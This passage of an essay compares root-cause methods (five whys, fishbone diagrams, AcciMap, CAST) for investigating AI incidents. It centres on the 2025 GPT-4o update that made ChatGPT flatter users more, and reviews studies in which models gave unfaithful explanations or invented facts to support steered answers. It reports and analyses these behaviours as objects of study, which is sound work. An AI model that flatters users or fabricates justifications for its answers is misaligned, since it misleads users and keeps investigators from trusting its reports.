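John Allspaw, an engineer who writes about software operations, thinks that "why?" is the wrong question even for people. *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014), on his blog Kitchen Soap, criticizes a chain in which a server failed because an engineer misused an obscure subsystem, which happened because the engineer lacked training. The chain ends with the shortcomings of the engineer and a manager, without establishing how the engineer used the system or why that seemed sensible at the time. Allspaw would ask how people did the work, what gave them confidence in it, and what trade-offs and time pressure they faced.

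Asking "Why did OpenAI ignore its testers?" about the GPT-4o launch encourages people to make excuses. Investigators could instead ask "How did the people approving the launch weigh the testers' comments?" and compare the description they get with the messages. Allspaw goes further and argues that investigators construct causes rather than find them. That fairly describes how investigators choose causes for a report, but whether the approval signal made GPT-4o flatter people more often is a factual question that an experiment could settle.

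Unlike the pump in Ohno's example, a chatbot can be asked why it failed. It will answer fluently, but an investigator should not treat the answer as evidence of the cause. People's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable too. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a 1977 study in which Nisbett and Wilson asked healthy people why they preferred one item to another. The participants gave plausible reasons that did not match how they had chosen.

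Researchers can test a model's account of its behaviour by causing the behaviour themselves, so that they know the real cause. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found a pattern in models' internal activity that predicted the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. Strengthening or reversing such a pattern could change the answer. When the researchers pushed models towards wrong answers in this way, the models sometimes invented facts in their written reasoning to support the answer, and sometimes reached it without any valid argument.

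A model's explanation of its own error can be plausible and still be weak evidence of the cause. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and genders, then revealed the truth and asked the models to explain their choices. One model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. It also had the lowest accuracy of the six when it saw the answers without any context (23%, where guessing would give 33%) and the highest average confidence (88%). With only three exam answers, the study can't show how common this is. The model may have been right about the stereotyping, but it had just seen the correct matches, and anyone who had seen them could have offered the same diagnosis.

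The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models for decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, together with explanations. Other models then predicted what each would decide in a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

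gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Each model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. This counts against the view in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs.

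However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

Even the successful explanations only help to show which features of a case, such as a patient's age, sway a model. An investigator needs to know which rewards or examples in training made it respond to those features. A newer chatbot might explain the GPT-4o incident correctly by repeating OpenAI's account from its training data, but that would add no independent evidence. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes more generally that a model's description of itself can be true without arising from the process it describes. Sycophancy is another problem,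 since a model that flatters its users may also agree with an investigator's theory.

A model's explanation of its own decision can still suggest something to test. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) changes one detail of the input, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the detail. An investigator should repeat this check on every model version involved, because *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* found that faithfulness differed sharply between two stages of the same model's training.

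### When the method is good enough

The five whys is quick, takes few resources and needs no statistics. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends it for a "very superficial review of a simple problem", such as a patient reaching the operating theatre late because a trolley had a broken rail and nobody had scheduled its maintenance. The guide rules it out as a main technique for safety incidents in complex systems. Card would drop it from investigations and keep it for teaching.

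The NHS position also seems right for AI. A short chain suits Grok's altered system prompt because the first link is quick to test. The next question is why someone was able to alter the prompt, and access records can help answer it.

Paradies, whose company sells a competing method, asks how anyone can know that a problem is simple before solving it. The swap test gives a partial answer. If reversing one setting restores the old failure rate, a short chain of whys may be enough to explain the fault, but the chain can still stop too soon. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?* describes a support team that traced a frozen service to two incompatible settings and promised to forbid the combination. The team did not ask why the software had allowed it, or why somebody had turned both settings on.

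Branching versions fix part of the method. *A systematic approach to root cause analysis using 3×5 why's technique* (2018) runs separate chains for how the problem occurred, for human issues and for systemic ones. An investigator using this scheme would have kept both GPT-4o chains. But investigators can fill the extra branches with guesses as easily as with facts, and Minoura's trainees ended up with so many causes that nobody could tell which were important.

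### Working rules

An investigator who uses the five whys on an AI incident should branch at every step by asking what else could have produced the same result and whether several causes had to act together. It helps to ask separately why the behaviour arose and why nobody stopped it.

Each link in the chain needs a test or a record to support it. The Lean Thinker suggests asking what else would be true if the answer were right. For example, if users' ratings taught GPT-4o to flatter, the responses that earned a thumbs-up should be more flattering than those that earned a thumbs-down. OpenAI could check that without retraining any model. Finding this difference would support the link but not prove it.

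Links without a test or record can stay in the analysis if the investigator marks them as untested. For the GPT-4o update, the public evidence gives this result:

| Link | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The new model version caused the rise in flattery | OpenAI restored the old version and called its answers more balanced | Partly tested; no published rates |
| Good test results led OpenAI to launch | OpenAI's account | Company statement; internal records could confirm it |
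| A sycophancy test would have stopped the launch | None | Untested |
| The approval reward increased sycophancy | OpenAI's belief, and a newspaper's report of an internal finding | Probable, but no published test |
| Memory increased sycophancy | OpenAI saw this in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect | Untested as a cause of the overall rise |
| Fresher data increased sycophancy | OpenAI said only that it may have played a part | Untested |

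The third row is easy to overlook because the release chain seems well documented. OpenAI launched the model despite its testers' unease, and might have done the same despite a poor score on a sycophancy test. Such a test would have prevented the incident only if someone with the authority to stop the launch had been willing to use it.

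## Fishbone diagrams

A fishbone diagram, also called a cause-and-effect diagram, shows all the candidate causes of an incident so that an investigator can keep considering them until there is evidence to choose between them, whereas the five whys makes the investigator follow one cause and drop the others. Ishikawa developed the fishbone diagram in 1943, according to Reshef's *Fishbone Diagram*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Alberta.

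The team writes the effect at the head of the fish and draws a spine back from it. Bones branch off the spine, one for each category of causes. The team adds causes to each bone, then finds sub-causes by asking "why?" or "how might that happen?" until the answers stop being useful. It then checks the diagram for gaps and discusses which causes matter most. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) gives an example in which the effect is a failed aircraft tyre. One cause in the machinery category is "mismatched tyres", and a sub-cause is that someone had replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

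A team can start a fishbone diagram by drawing the categories or by listing the causes. Reshef warns that when the categories come first, people leave out causes that don't fit any of them. Listing the causes first makes the diagram harder to draw but gives a fuller list. This order is safer for an AI incident because the usual categories come from factories.

### Categories for a trained model

Ishikawa's general categories are called the six Ms in English. The American Society for Quality (ASQ) defines them as materials (parts, ingredients and supplies), machinery (equipment, including software), methods (procedures and techniques), measurement (indicators and measuring devices), manpower (people and their skills) and Mother Nature (the environment). Ishikawa encouraged teams to choose their own names, so investigators of AI incidents can change the list.

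The categories Machinery and Mother Nature apply fairly well to AI incidents. A bug in the software that runs a model belongs under Machinery, and an unusual event in the outside world belongs under Mother Nature.

The measurement category of a fishbone diagram fits reinforcement learning badly because the score changes the model, whereas a faulty gauge in a factory usually lets bad parts through without changing their shape. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are measurements, but OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on them, so they could equally go under materials or methods.

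The materials bone would combine the web text used in pretraining with the ideal answers used in fine-tuning, although developers can change one without the other. The methods bone would include nearly everything else that developers do. Manpower usually means employees, but users also help to train a model when they rate its answers.

Seven bones suit a language model better:

- **Pretraining data:** the large collection of text behind the base model.
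- **Post-training data:** the example answers used in fine-tuning.
- **Reward signals:** the scores used in reinforcement learning, and their weights.
- **Evaluation:** tests that developers use to judge a model but not to train it.
- **Deployment layer:** the system prompt, settings, tools, filters, memory and monitoring.
- **Users and context:** who uses the system, for what, and with what outside material.
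- **Organisation:** decisions, approvals, deadlines and responsibilities.

This list divides causes more finely than Ezell and colleagues' three factor types, and would split their system factors across several bones. It roughly follows the order in which developers build and release a model. Ishikawa drew some diagrams this way, with one bone for each production step, and Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies do the same.

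The list has no category for bugs in the training code. An investigator who has not ruled out such a bug should add a bone for it, since a team that misses a category will probably miss the causes in it too.

### Known and potential causes

An outside investigator can rarely confirm which causes belong on the training bones. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, faced the same difficulty with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that seldom explain how a system worked. Their Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy has three linked sets of labels. Goals describe what the system was for, such as translation. Methods describe the technology, such as a transformer neural network. Failures describe technical causes, such as concept drift, in which learned patterns no longer hold because the world has changed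 since training.

An annotator starts with the goal, which is nearly always clear from the reports. The annotator then uses expert knowledge and earlier incidents with the same goal to infer which methods the system probably used, and uses incidents that share those methods to identify likely failure causes. The annotator ties each label to a passage in the reports, explains the choice, and marks the label "known" if it is nearly certain to be relevant, or "potential" if it is less certain but well supported.

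In the first 41 incidents, Pittaras and McGregor recorded an average of 3.78 technical failure causes per incident, and they marked 51% of all labels as only "potential". The share of "potential" labels was probably higher among failure causes alone, because the systems' goals are easy to identify.

Labeling causes as "known" or "potential" is useful on a fishbone diagram, but borrowing causes from earlier incidents can repeat old guesses. If annotators guess the same cause for several chatbots, the next annotator will find it in the records and may guess it again. Past incidents are a good reason to add a cause to the diagram, but they can't justify changing its label from "potential" to "known".

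### The GPT-4o diagram

The head of the diagram reads, "From late April 2025, ChatGPT flattered its users much more often than before." The entries come from the account OpenAI published on 2 May, and the labels are original to this analysis.

| Bone | Entry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Fresher data, if OpenAI added it at this stage | Potential |
| Post-training data | Fresher data, if OpenAI added it at this stage | Potential |
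| Reward signals | New reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Potential |
| Reward signals | Weaker influence of the primary reward signal | Potential |
| Evaluation | No sycophancy test in the release checks | Known |
| Evaluation | A/B tests that measured what users liked, without enough detail to reveal sycophancy | Known |
| Deployment layer | Users' stored memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases | Potential |
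| Users and context | Users' tendency to prefer agreeable answers | Potential |
| Organisation | Launch rules that did not formally treat personality problems as a reason to block a release | Known |
| Organisation | Decision to launch despite some testers' unease | Known |

The wording of the head determines what belongs on the diagram. OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This change could have made the flattery more harmful, but it doesn't explain why the flattery increased, so it would belong on a diagram with harm to users at its head.

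Both chains from the five-whys analysis fit on the fishbone diagram, the reward chain on the reward bone and the release chain on the evaluation and organisation bones. The diagram also includes memory and fresher data, which were missing from the reward chain. The team does not have to decide at the start whether it is investigating a training problem or a launch problem.

The diagram also shows where evidence is missing. OpenAI did not say whether the fresher data went into pretraining or post-training, so fresher data appears twice. OpenAI listed user feedback, memory and fresher data "among others", and an investigator would ask what the others were. But Koessler and Schuett caution that the method sometimes only arranges what people already know, and that is largely true here.

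All the "known" entries concern evaluation or the organisation, and all the training entries are "potential", because OpenAI could look up which tests it had run but would need an experiment to learn what a reward signal did. The labels therefore don't show that the launch process mattered more than training. A "known" entry may also fail the but-for test. For example, the incident might have happened even if OpenAI had tested for sycophancy.

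### What the bones leave out

OpenAI mainly suspected a combination of changes, which does not fit on any single bone. The entry "weaker influence of the primary reward signal" records the result of the combination but not how the changes produced it. Koessler and Schuett list this limitation of the method, which does not account for feedback loops or causes that strengthen each other. An investigator can list the suspected changes together beside the diagram and later measure their combined effect by experiment.

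Some causes on one bone also act through another. Users' preference for agreeable answers is under "users and context", but it could affect training only through a signal such as the ratings. It could also affect the evaluation, because OpenAI's A/B tests used thumbs ratings as one measure, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training on the ratings made GPT-4o more flattering, the flattery would then have improved its ratings in the test. The A/B test was therefore not a fully independent check on the new reward, but the diagram puts the preference, the reward and the test on three separate bones and doesn't connect them.

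The finished diagram does not rank its causes either, as Reshef points out. A bone with many causes on it can look important only because the participants knew more about that part of the process.

### Choosing what to test

Teams often rank the causes by voting. Reshef's *Creating a Fishbone Diagram* suggests asking each member to name the top three root causes, and later adding up everyone's rankings of the main categories. A vote can be a reasonable way to decide what to examine first, but reporting the winning entry as the cause is a misuse, because the vote shows only what the participants believe. Internal politics can also influence the vote. After a bad launch, the people who built a reward signal and the people who approved the release each have a reason to vote for a cause that implicates the other group.

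It is better to choose tests by how much work they take and which causes they could rule out than by how many people vote for each cause. Few people might vote for memory as the main cause of GPT-4o's flattery, but that test should come early because an engineer can run the same prompts with memory on and off without retraining anything. Testing the ratings reward means training another model without it, so that test may have to wait even if everyone thinks the reward is to blame.

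Another common misuse is to list "training data" as a cause. Everything a trained model does depends on its training data, so the entry is true of every failure. It is equally true of the March version of GPT-4o, which flattered people less, and it doesn't identify anything specific to change.

The remedy is for each entry to name a specific dataset, reward or decision that could have been different. For example, "training data" becomes "the fresher data added for the April update", which OpenAI could have left out. "Human feedback" becomes "the thumbs reward, at the weight OpenAI gave it", since OpenAI could have lowered the weight or not used the reward. If nobody can describe the alternative, the entry is too vague. An outsider who can't name the dataset can note which record would identify it, such as the list of changes between the March and April versions.

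Reshef advises teams to stop adding causes when they have no authority to address them, which would be a poor rule for many AI incidents. A company that builds a product on another developer's model has no authority over the model's training, so under this rule it would leave the first three bones empty and probably blame its own system prompt.

### Evidence that the method works

There is little controlled evidence on fishbone diagrams. In *A Statistical Comparison of Three Root Cause Analysis Tools* (Doggett, 2004), 72 undergraduates used three tools on sample problems, one a week: the fishbone diagram; an interrelationship diagram, which connects factors with arrows; and a current reality tree, which traces several symptoms back to a common cause through logical steps. The students rated the fishbone best at identifying categories of causes and much easier to use than the tree.

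Groups using the fishbone diagram seldom identified a specific root cause, and only one found a cause that was both reasonable and specific enough to act on. Groups using the tree found such a cause more than half the time, and took 30 minutes on average, compared with 26 for the fishbone groups. Groups using the interrelationship diagram often chose the factor with the most outgoing arrows and stopped analysing.

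Doggett's students were beginners who had to settle on a root cause by discussion alone. The result is a strong reason not to end an investigation with a fishbone diagram, but it matters less if the team uses the diagram only to list causes to test.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Root Cause Analysis in Post Mortem Analysis* (Bjørnson, Wang and Arisholm, 2009) compared an existing way of reviewing software projects with a new version that used less rigid diagrams. The new version was better for identifying possible root causes. *Diagrams or structural lists in software project retrospectives* (Lehtinen, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2015) describes this as showing that a network diagram, in which any cause can link to any other, works better than a fishbone. But the new version also had each person participate more actively, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the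 diagram.

Lehtinen and colleagues ran an experiment with 11 student software teams, comparing a network diagram with an indented list. Teams found an average of 107 causes with the network and 94 with the list, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Causes with more than one effect made up 7.5% of the causes in the networks and 3.5% of those in the lists, a significant difference (p = 0.010). No team used a fishbone, so this evidence is indirect. However, the fishbone shares a weakness with the list, since a team using either has to repeat a cause for each effect it explains.

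Neither student experiment involved an AI incident or checked whether the listed causes were the real ones. The diagram may also omit some of the team's reasoning. *Fishbone diagrams*, a Danish study of stress at work, found that the diagrams from 22 workshops in six organisations only partly reflected the discussions. An investigator should keep notes of the meeting as well as the diagram, and can then redraw the causes as a network. For GPT-4o, arrows would run from users' preferences to both the ratings reward and the A/B test.

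## AcciMap: causes across the levels of an organisation and its regulators

An AcciMap is a diagram of boxes and arrows that connects an accident to causes at every level, from the equipment up to the government. The arrows can show how one cause acted through another, which a fishbone diagram can't do. The levels prompt an investigator to look beyond the team that built the failed system and the company that employs it.

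*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) treats safety as the control of a dangerous process by people at several levels. A government passes laws, and regulators and industry associations turn them into rules. A company turns the rules into policy, its managers turn the policy into plans, and its staff carry out the plans. Information should also travel back up through work logs, incident reports and safety reviews. Rasmussen complained that lawyers, economists, psychologists and engineers each studied their own level, and that too few people studied how the levels affected one another.

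The levels also change at different speeds, with technology changing fastest, management more slowly and law slowest. Rasmussen wrote that regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. By contrast, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

### Drift towards the edge of safe operation

Rasmussen pictures work as movement within three boundaries. The company fails economically if work crosses the first, the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second, and the work becomes unsafe if it crosses the third. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. People also vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Constant pressure turns this variation into a drift towards the safety boundary.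 Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they continue.

Several layers of defence can hide the drift. If a worker bypasses one safeguard and the others hold, nothing visible happens. What one person can safely do therefore depends on whether other people, often in departments that person never sees, have weakened or bypassed the remaining safeguards.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The causes included too many passengers, overloaded trucks, a transfer to a port where the ship had to dock differently, and time pressure on the crew. Several decision-makers had each tried to save money in their own part of the operation, and none could see the whole operation. Rasmussen argues that these conditions had already set up the accident, so if somebody had prevented the final error, another would probably have triggered it later.

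The GPT-4o update partly fits this account. There was no release test for sycophancy, so a weaker primary reward signal would not have triggered a warning. Sam Altman blamed the last couple of updates, which also suggests a drift. But two or three versions are little evidence of a trend, and the known pressure was towards answers that users liked, which is not quite the same as pressure towards cheaper or easier work.

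Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to make the safety boundary visible to the people working near it. A sycophancy test in the release checks could do this. However, *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) warns that adding one safety barrier after another makes a system more complex and encourages risk-taking. People who trust the new test may pay less attention to testers who say a model feels wrong.

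### How to draw one

An early AcciMap in Rasmussen's paper shows how a truck came to leave the road and spill oil into a drinking-water supply. The map has six levels: government policy and budgeting; regulatory bodies and associations; local government; company planning; physical processes and people's actions; and equipment and surroundings. Chains of boxes link national transport policy and the road budget, through road maintenance and delivery schedules, to the truck's speed and a boulder at the roadside.

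Rasmussen gave little guidance on drawing these diagrams. Branford, Hopkins and Naikar, in *Guidelines for ACCIMAP Analysis*, supplied a standard procedure. Igene, Johnson and Long (2021), in *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare*, summarise it in nine steps:

1. Draw a blank chart with its levels.
2. Identify the outcome, which goes at the bottom.
3. List contributing factors from the evidence.
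4. Assign each factor to a level.
5. Word each factor to suit its level.
6. Draw arrows from causes to effects.
7. Fill the gaps in the chains.
8. Check the causal logic.
9. Write practical recommendations.

This version has only four levels: external, organisational, physical events and people's actions, and outcomes. External causes are those the organisation can't control.

HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, a guide from an oil and gas industry group, gives more detailed rules. A factor belongs on the map if it passes the but-for test. An arrow can go from A to B only if B would probably not have happened without A and B follows from A with no step missing between them. Each box should state what went wrong, so "inadequate training" is acceptable and "training" is not. Boxes at the organisational level and above describe conditions instead of naming individuals. All arrows point down towards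 the outcome, and every chain should reach at least the organisational level.

The test for factors excludes some failures that OpenAI admitted. The company did not announce the April update in advance, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and its release notes contained too little information. Better notes might have helped users understand what they were seeing, but the model would have flattered them just as much. These failures belong on a map only if the outcome it traces is harm to users.

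### Where training belongs

The standard levels have no obvious place for model training. One option is to put training choices at the company level, under technical management. This placement shows that people made those choices, and it keeps the map comparable with AcciMaps from other industries.

But training also has results that nobody chose. A developer decides to add a reward signal and can reverse that decision. OpenAI suspected that its primary reward signal had lost influence, which would be an effect of training rather than a decision or an event in the deployed product. An investigator would need an experiment to confirm it. If the decision and the suspected effect both go in the management level, a guess about how the model learned looks like a fact about how the company was run.

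The other option is a separate level for model development, between company management and the events of the incident. Analysts in other fields have changed the levels in similar ways. Wienen, Bukhsh and colleagues (2026), in *TRAM*, adapted AcciMap for telecommunications after analysing a complete service outage that followed a cyberattack. They added a layer for data, applications and digital infrastructure, which had no explicit place on the standard map. *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation* used eight levels for a crash at a level crossing in Bangladesh, adding national and international committees at the top. Igene (2021), in *Development and assessment of the reliability and validity*, a thesis on IT-related incidents in healthcare, instead proposes combining the standard map with a list of factors specific to the field.

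An AcciMap of an AI incident is better with a separate level for the model's training, especially when one company builds a product on another company's model. A standard map of the product company's incident would put all the training under "external", beside legislation and market forces. However, a team might stop at the separate level and blame the training without asking who approved it. HPOG's rule that every chain should reach the organisational level helps to prevent this.

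### The GPT-4o map

The table gives an illustrative AcciMap of the GPT-4o incident with the extra level. OpenAI has not published one. "Documented" means OpenAI's account of 2 May states the fact, and "inferred" means the box rests on a belief or a reasonable guess. The last column lists the boxes each arrow leads to.

| Level | Box | Status | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and regulators | 1. No outside rule required a sycophancy test before launch | Inferred | 5 |
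| Market and users | 2. AI companies were competing for users | Inferred | 4 |
| Market and users | 3. Users' feedback can favour agreeable answers | Documented | 11, 12 |
| Company management | 4. Managers put a high value on users coming back | Inferred | 13 |
| Company management | 5. No release test measured sycophancy | Documented | 13 |
| Company management | 6. Launch rules did not formally treat personality problems as a reason to block a release | Documented | 13 |
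| Company management | 7. OpenAI often tested training changes separately, then combined them | Documented | 9 |
| Model development | 8. Developers added a reward based on users' ratings | Documented | 10, 11 |
| Model development | 9. They combined it with changes involving memory and fresher data | Documented | 10 |
| Model development | 10. The primary reward signal lost influence | Inferred | 11 |
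| Events | 11. Training produced a more sycophantic model | Documented | 12, 14 |
| Events | 12. Users in the A/B test seemed to like it | Documented | 13 |
| Events | 13. OpenAI launched it despite some testers' unease | Documented | 14 |
| Outcome | 14. ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic | Documented | None |

Two of the three boxes in the top two levels are inferred. For box 1, *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) confirms only a related gap, that industries had no standard way to report AI incidents and the main incident databases were voluntary. Pittaras and McGregor contrast this with aviation, which has long had mandatory reporting that includes analytical findings. The map leaves out the lack of a reporting system because a proper report of an earlier case of sycophancy probably wouldn't have led OpenAI to test for it. OpenAI had already discussed the risk for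 some time without adding a test.

Box 4 is needed to pass the second arrow test. Competition can affect a launch only through what people in the company value, so an arrow straight from competition to the launch would skip a step. There is little evidence for the box. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI knew that users returned more often to the new version, but the company didn't say in its account how much this counted in the decision.

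No arrow leads into box 8, which breaks HPOG's rule about reaching the organisational level. OpenAI's stated reason for rewarding approval was that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An arrow from box 4 would instead imply that OpenAI did it to keep its users. HPOG tells analysts to fill such gaps, but an analyst with only public sources would be guessing. It is better to leave the gap and name the record that could fill it, in this case the proposal or approval for the new reward.

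### What the arrows assert

Most of the boxes on the GPT-4o map are documented, but only four of the 16 arrows have direct support. OpenAI described its usual practice of combining changes (arrow 7 to 9) and said that it launched because users in the test had responded well (arrow 12 to 13). The rollback supports the two arrows into the outcome. The other twelve arrows are inferences, including all five that lead into boxes 10 and 11 and are meant to explain what happened in training.

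An arrow from "ratings reward" to "more sycophantic model" means that the reward changed the behaviour. Under HPOG's test, the reward is a cause if the behaviour would probably have been absent without it, but an analyst drawing the map can decide this only by judgement. Solid arrows make that judgement look like a finding. Investigators should therefore mark the arrows as well as the boxes, for example by using dashed lines for untested links.

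The first arrow test is a but-for test, so it can miss causes when several training changes contribute to the same effect. If either the ratings reward or the memory and data changes would have been enough on their own to weaken the primary signal's influence, neither arrow into box 10 passes the test, although the changes together caused the loss. An investigator who suspects this should put the changes in one box. Rasmussen's truck map used "&" symbols at some points where causes combined, but an "&" above box 10 would mean that all the changes were necessary, which is more than OpenAI said.

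Loops are also hard to show on an AcciMap, because every arrow has to point down. If OpenAI had kept the April version and trained its successor on the new ratings, agreeable answers could have earned high ratings, which could have made the next model more agreeable. Wienen and colleagues found a similar loop in a telecommunications accident and added notation for it, with a valve symbol where somebody broke the loop. In the hypothetical OpenAI case, the valve would go on the link from ratings to training.

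### What published AcciMaps have found

AcciMap has rarely been applied to AI. In *‘Remixing Rasmussen’*, Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues reviewed 26 studies from 2000 to 2015 that used AcciMaps in ten fields, which included aviation, public health and outdoor recreation but not computing. Apart from work on the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, the closest published case concerns ordinary software.

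*What can the Post Office 'Horizon' scandal teach about Artificial Intelligence deployment?* (Baber, King and colleagues, 2025) presents AcciMaps of cases involving Horizon, a computer system used by the British Post Office. When Horizon produced accounting errors, the Post Office accused the subpostmasters who ran its branches of theft, fraud and false accounting. More than 700 convictions have since been overturned. Baber and colleagues point to severe technical shortcomings, confirmation bias in the decisions to prosecute, and an assumption in UK law that computers make no mistakes unless someone proves otherwise. They argue that Horizon was a "black box" to everyone involved, though in different ways.

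Without the legal assumption, prosecutors would probably have had to demonstrate that Horizon's figures were reliable, and some of the cases might have failed. A search for the software bug alone would have missed this upper-level cause. But Horizon's errors came from faulty software, not from training, so the study can't show how well an AcciMap handles learned behaviour.

Kroll and colleagues describe a case that would test the method better, though they do not draw an AcciMap of it. Developers built a model to identify high-risk patients for extra care and used each patient's healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. In the United States, far less is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that using cost as the measure had hidden it.

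On an AcciMap, unequal spending would be a box at the level of society, and the decision to use cost as a measure would be a box in model development. Arrows would lead from both to the biased scores. An investigator could test these causal links by comparing the costs of equally ill patients, then retraining the model on a direct measure of illness. The map would also show why correcting the model would not make spending more equal.

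### Causes that fit any incident

The upper levels of an AcciMap can fill up with causes that are true but explain little. HPOG acknowledges that any causal chain could in theory go back to the big bang. The maps that Waterson and colleagues reviewed had 38 causal factors on average, and the largest had 71. HPOG asks for at least one recommendation for every factor that someone could change, so a large map produces many recommendations. Wienen and colleagues produced 136 from one accident and 63 from another, and had to add a step to rank them.

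Competition and missing rules, in boxes 1 and 2 of the GPT-4o map, could appear on the map of almost any chatbot failure, and they applied as much in March as in April. They may help explain why nobody stopped the launch, but on their own they can't explain why the new version flattered people more than the old one.

Kroll and colleagues list other conditions that make disasters more likely, such as constantly rushed work, short-term financial thinking and a culture of "no bad news", and observe that these are widespread in information technology. The list is therefore a good source of interview questions, but finding one of these conditions at a company does not explain a particular incident.

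Business pressure can still be a specific cause with evidence behind it. Kroll and colleagues report that this pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities while adding a new subsystem to the 737 MAX 8 airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety, but it worked differently in the airliner, in ways pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. This account is specific enough that an investigator can check both the suppressed safety activities and Boeing's argument against documents.

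An investigator of the GPT-4o update would look for similar details. Box 2 would be much stronger if it named a launch date that OpenAI had brought forward because of a competitor, and box 4 if it cited a daily-user target that managers had to meet that month. Box 1 would need a specific rule that could have required the test. If the records contain no such details, the investigator should move these boxes to a note on background conditions.

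A review and a test of AcciMap also give reasons for caution. Of the 26 studies that Waterson and colleagues reviewed, 15 gave no details of how the analysts had built their maps. Branford, who led the work on the standard guidelines, tested the method and concluded that it does not always identify the right causes or the best corrective actions. Waterson and colleagues reply that AcciMaps are mainly for understanding an accident and suggesting countermeasures, not for finding a root cause. That is a reasonable defence, but when the training cause is disputed, as it is for GPT-4o, an investigator has to use other evidence to settle it.

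## CAST: accidents as failures of control

An AcciMap charts the conditions behind an accident level by level. An investigator using CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) also asks what each person, team or program was controlling, and why that control did not prevent the accident. These questions apply even when every part worked, so the method is promising for investigating learned behaviour.

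### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) introduced the theory behind CAST. Older safety tools treat an accident as a chain of failures, so engineers try to keep parts from failing or put barriers between one failure and the next. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that this view leaves out too much when software controls the equipment. Software does not wear out, and it usually contributes to an accident by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that behaviour is unsafe.

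Leveson instead treats safety as keeping a process within limits, called safety constraints. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, acts on the process through control actions and learns about its state through feedback. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is what it takes to be true about the process. In a person this is a mental model, and in ordinary software it may be a set of stored values.

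A thermostat, for example, switches the boiler on and off (control actions), reads a thermometer (feedback) and stores the latest temperature (its process model). If somebody hangs the thermometer above a radiator, the house stays cold even though the thermostat, thermometer and boiler all work.

A loss is the harm that people want to prevent. Leveson uses "hazard" for a system state that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough, while the OECD uses the word for an event.

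Leveson applies the theory to an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after a maintenance stop and warming it with ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets, which produced gas and raised the pressure. A protective device then closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, but this trapped the gas inside. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded even though no safety device had failed.

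The operators had added heat when the reactor was already too hot because they thought it was warming too slowly, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They also expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart. Everyone, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the test.

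### The five parts of CAST

Joel Parker Henderson, in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory*, summarises Leveson's CAST handbook. An investigation has five parts:

1. **Assemble basic information.** Set the boundary of the system, describe the loss and the hazard, and state the safety constraint that would have prevented the hazard. List the events without conclusions or blame, and note the questions they raise.
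2. **Model the control structure.** Draw the existing controllers, with control actions running down the diagram and feedback running up.
3. **Analyse each component.** For each controller, establish what it contributed to the loss, what it took to be true, and why its actions made sense at the time.
4. **Find flaws in the structure as a whole.** Look for problems that affect several controllers, such as poor communication, missing safety information, cost pressure or gradual change.
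5. **Create an improvement programme.** Write recommendations, assign people to carry them out, and set up feedback to show whether they worked.

In the third part, the investigator looks beyond human error. Wong and Pawlicki illustrate this with a published case, to which they added plausible details. A cancer patient received radiation 10 cm from the intended place. The therapists had aimed the beam from a temporary mark on the skin instead of the tip of the tailbone. They believed the mark was the right reference because the datasheet pointed to a skin mark and the treatment plan had passed its check. They were also under strain because an ambulance crew had brought in another urgent patient without coordinating with them. Wong and Pawlicki note that CAST analysts avoid phrases such as "failure to", which imply blame.

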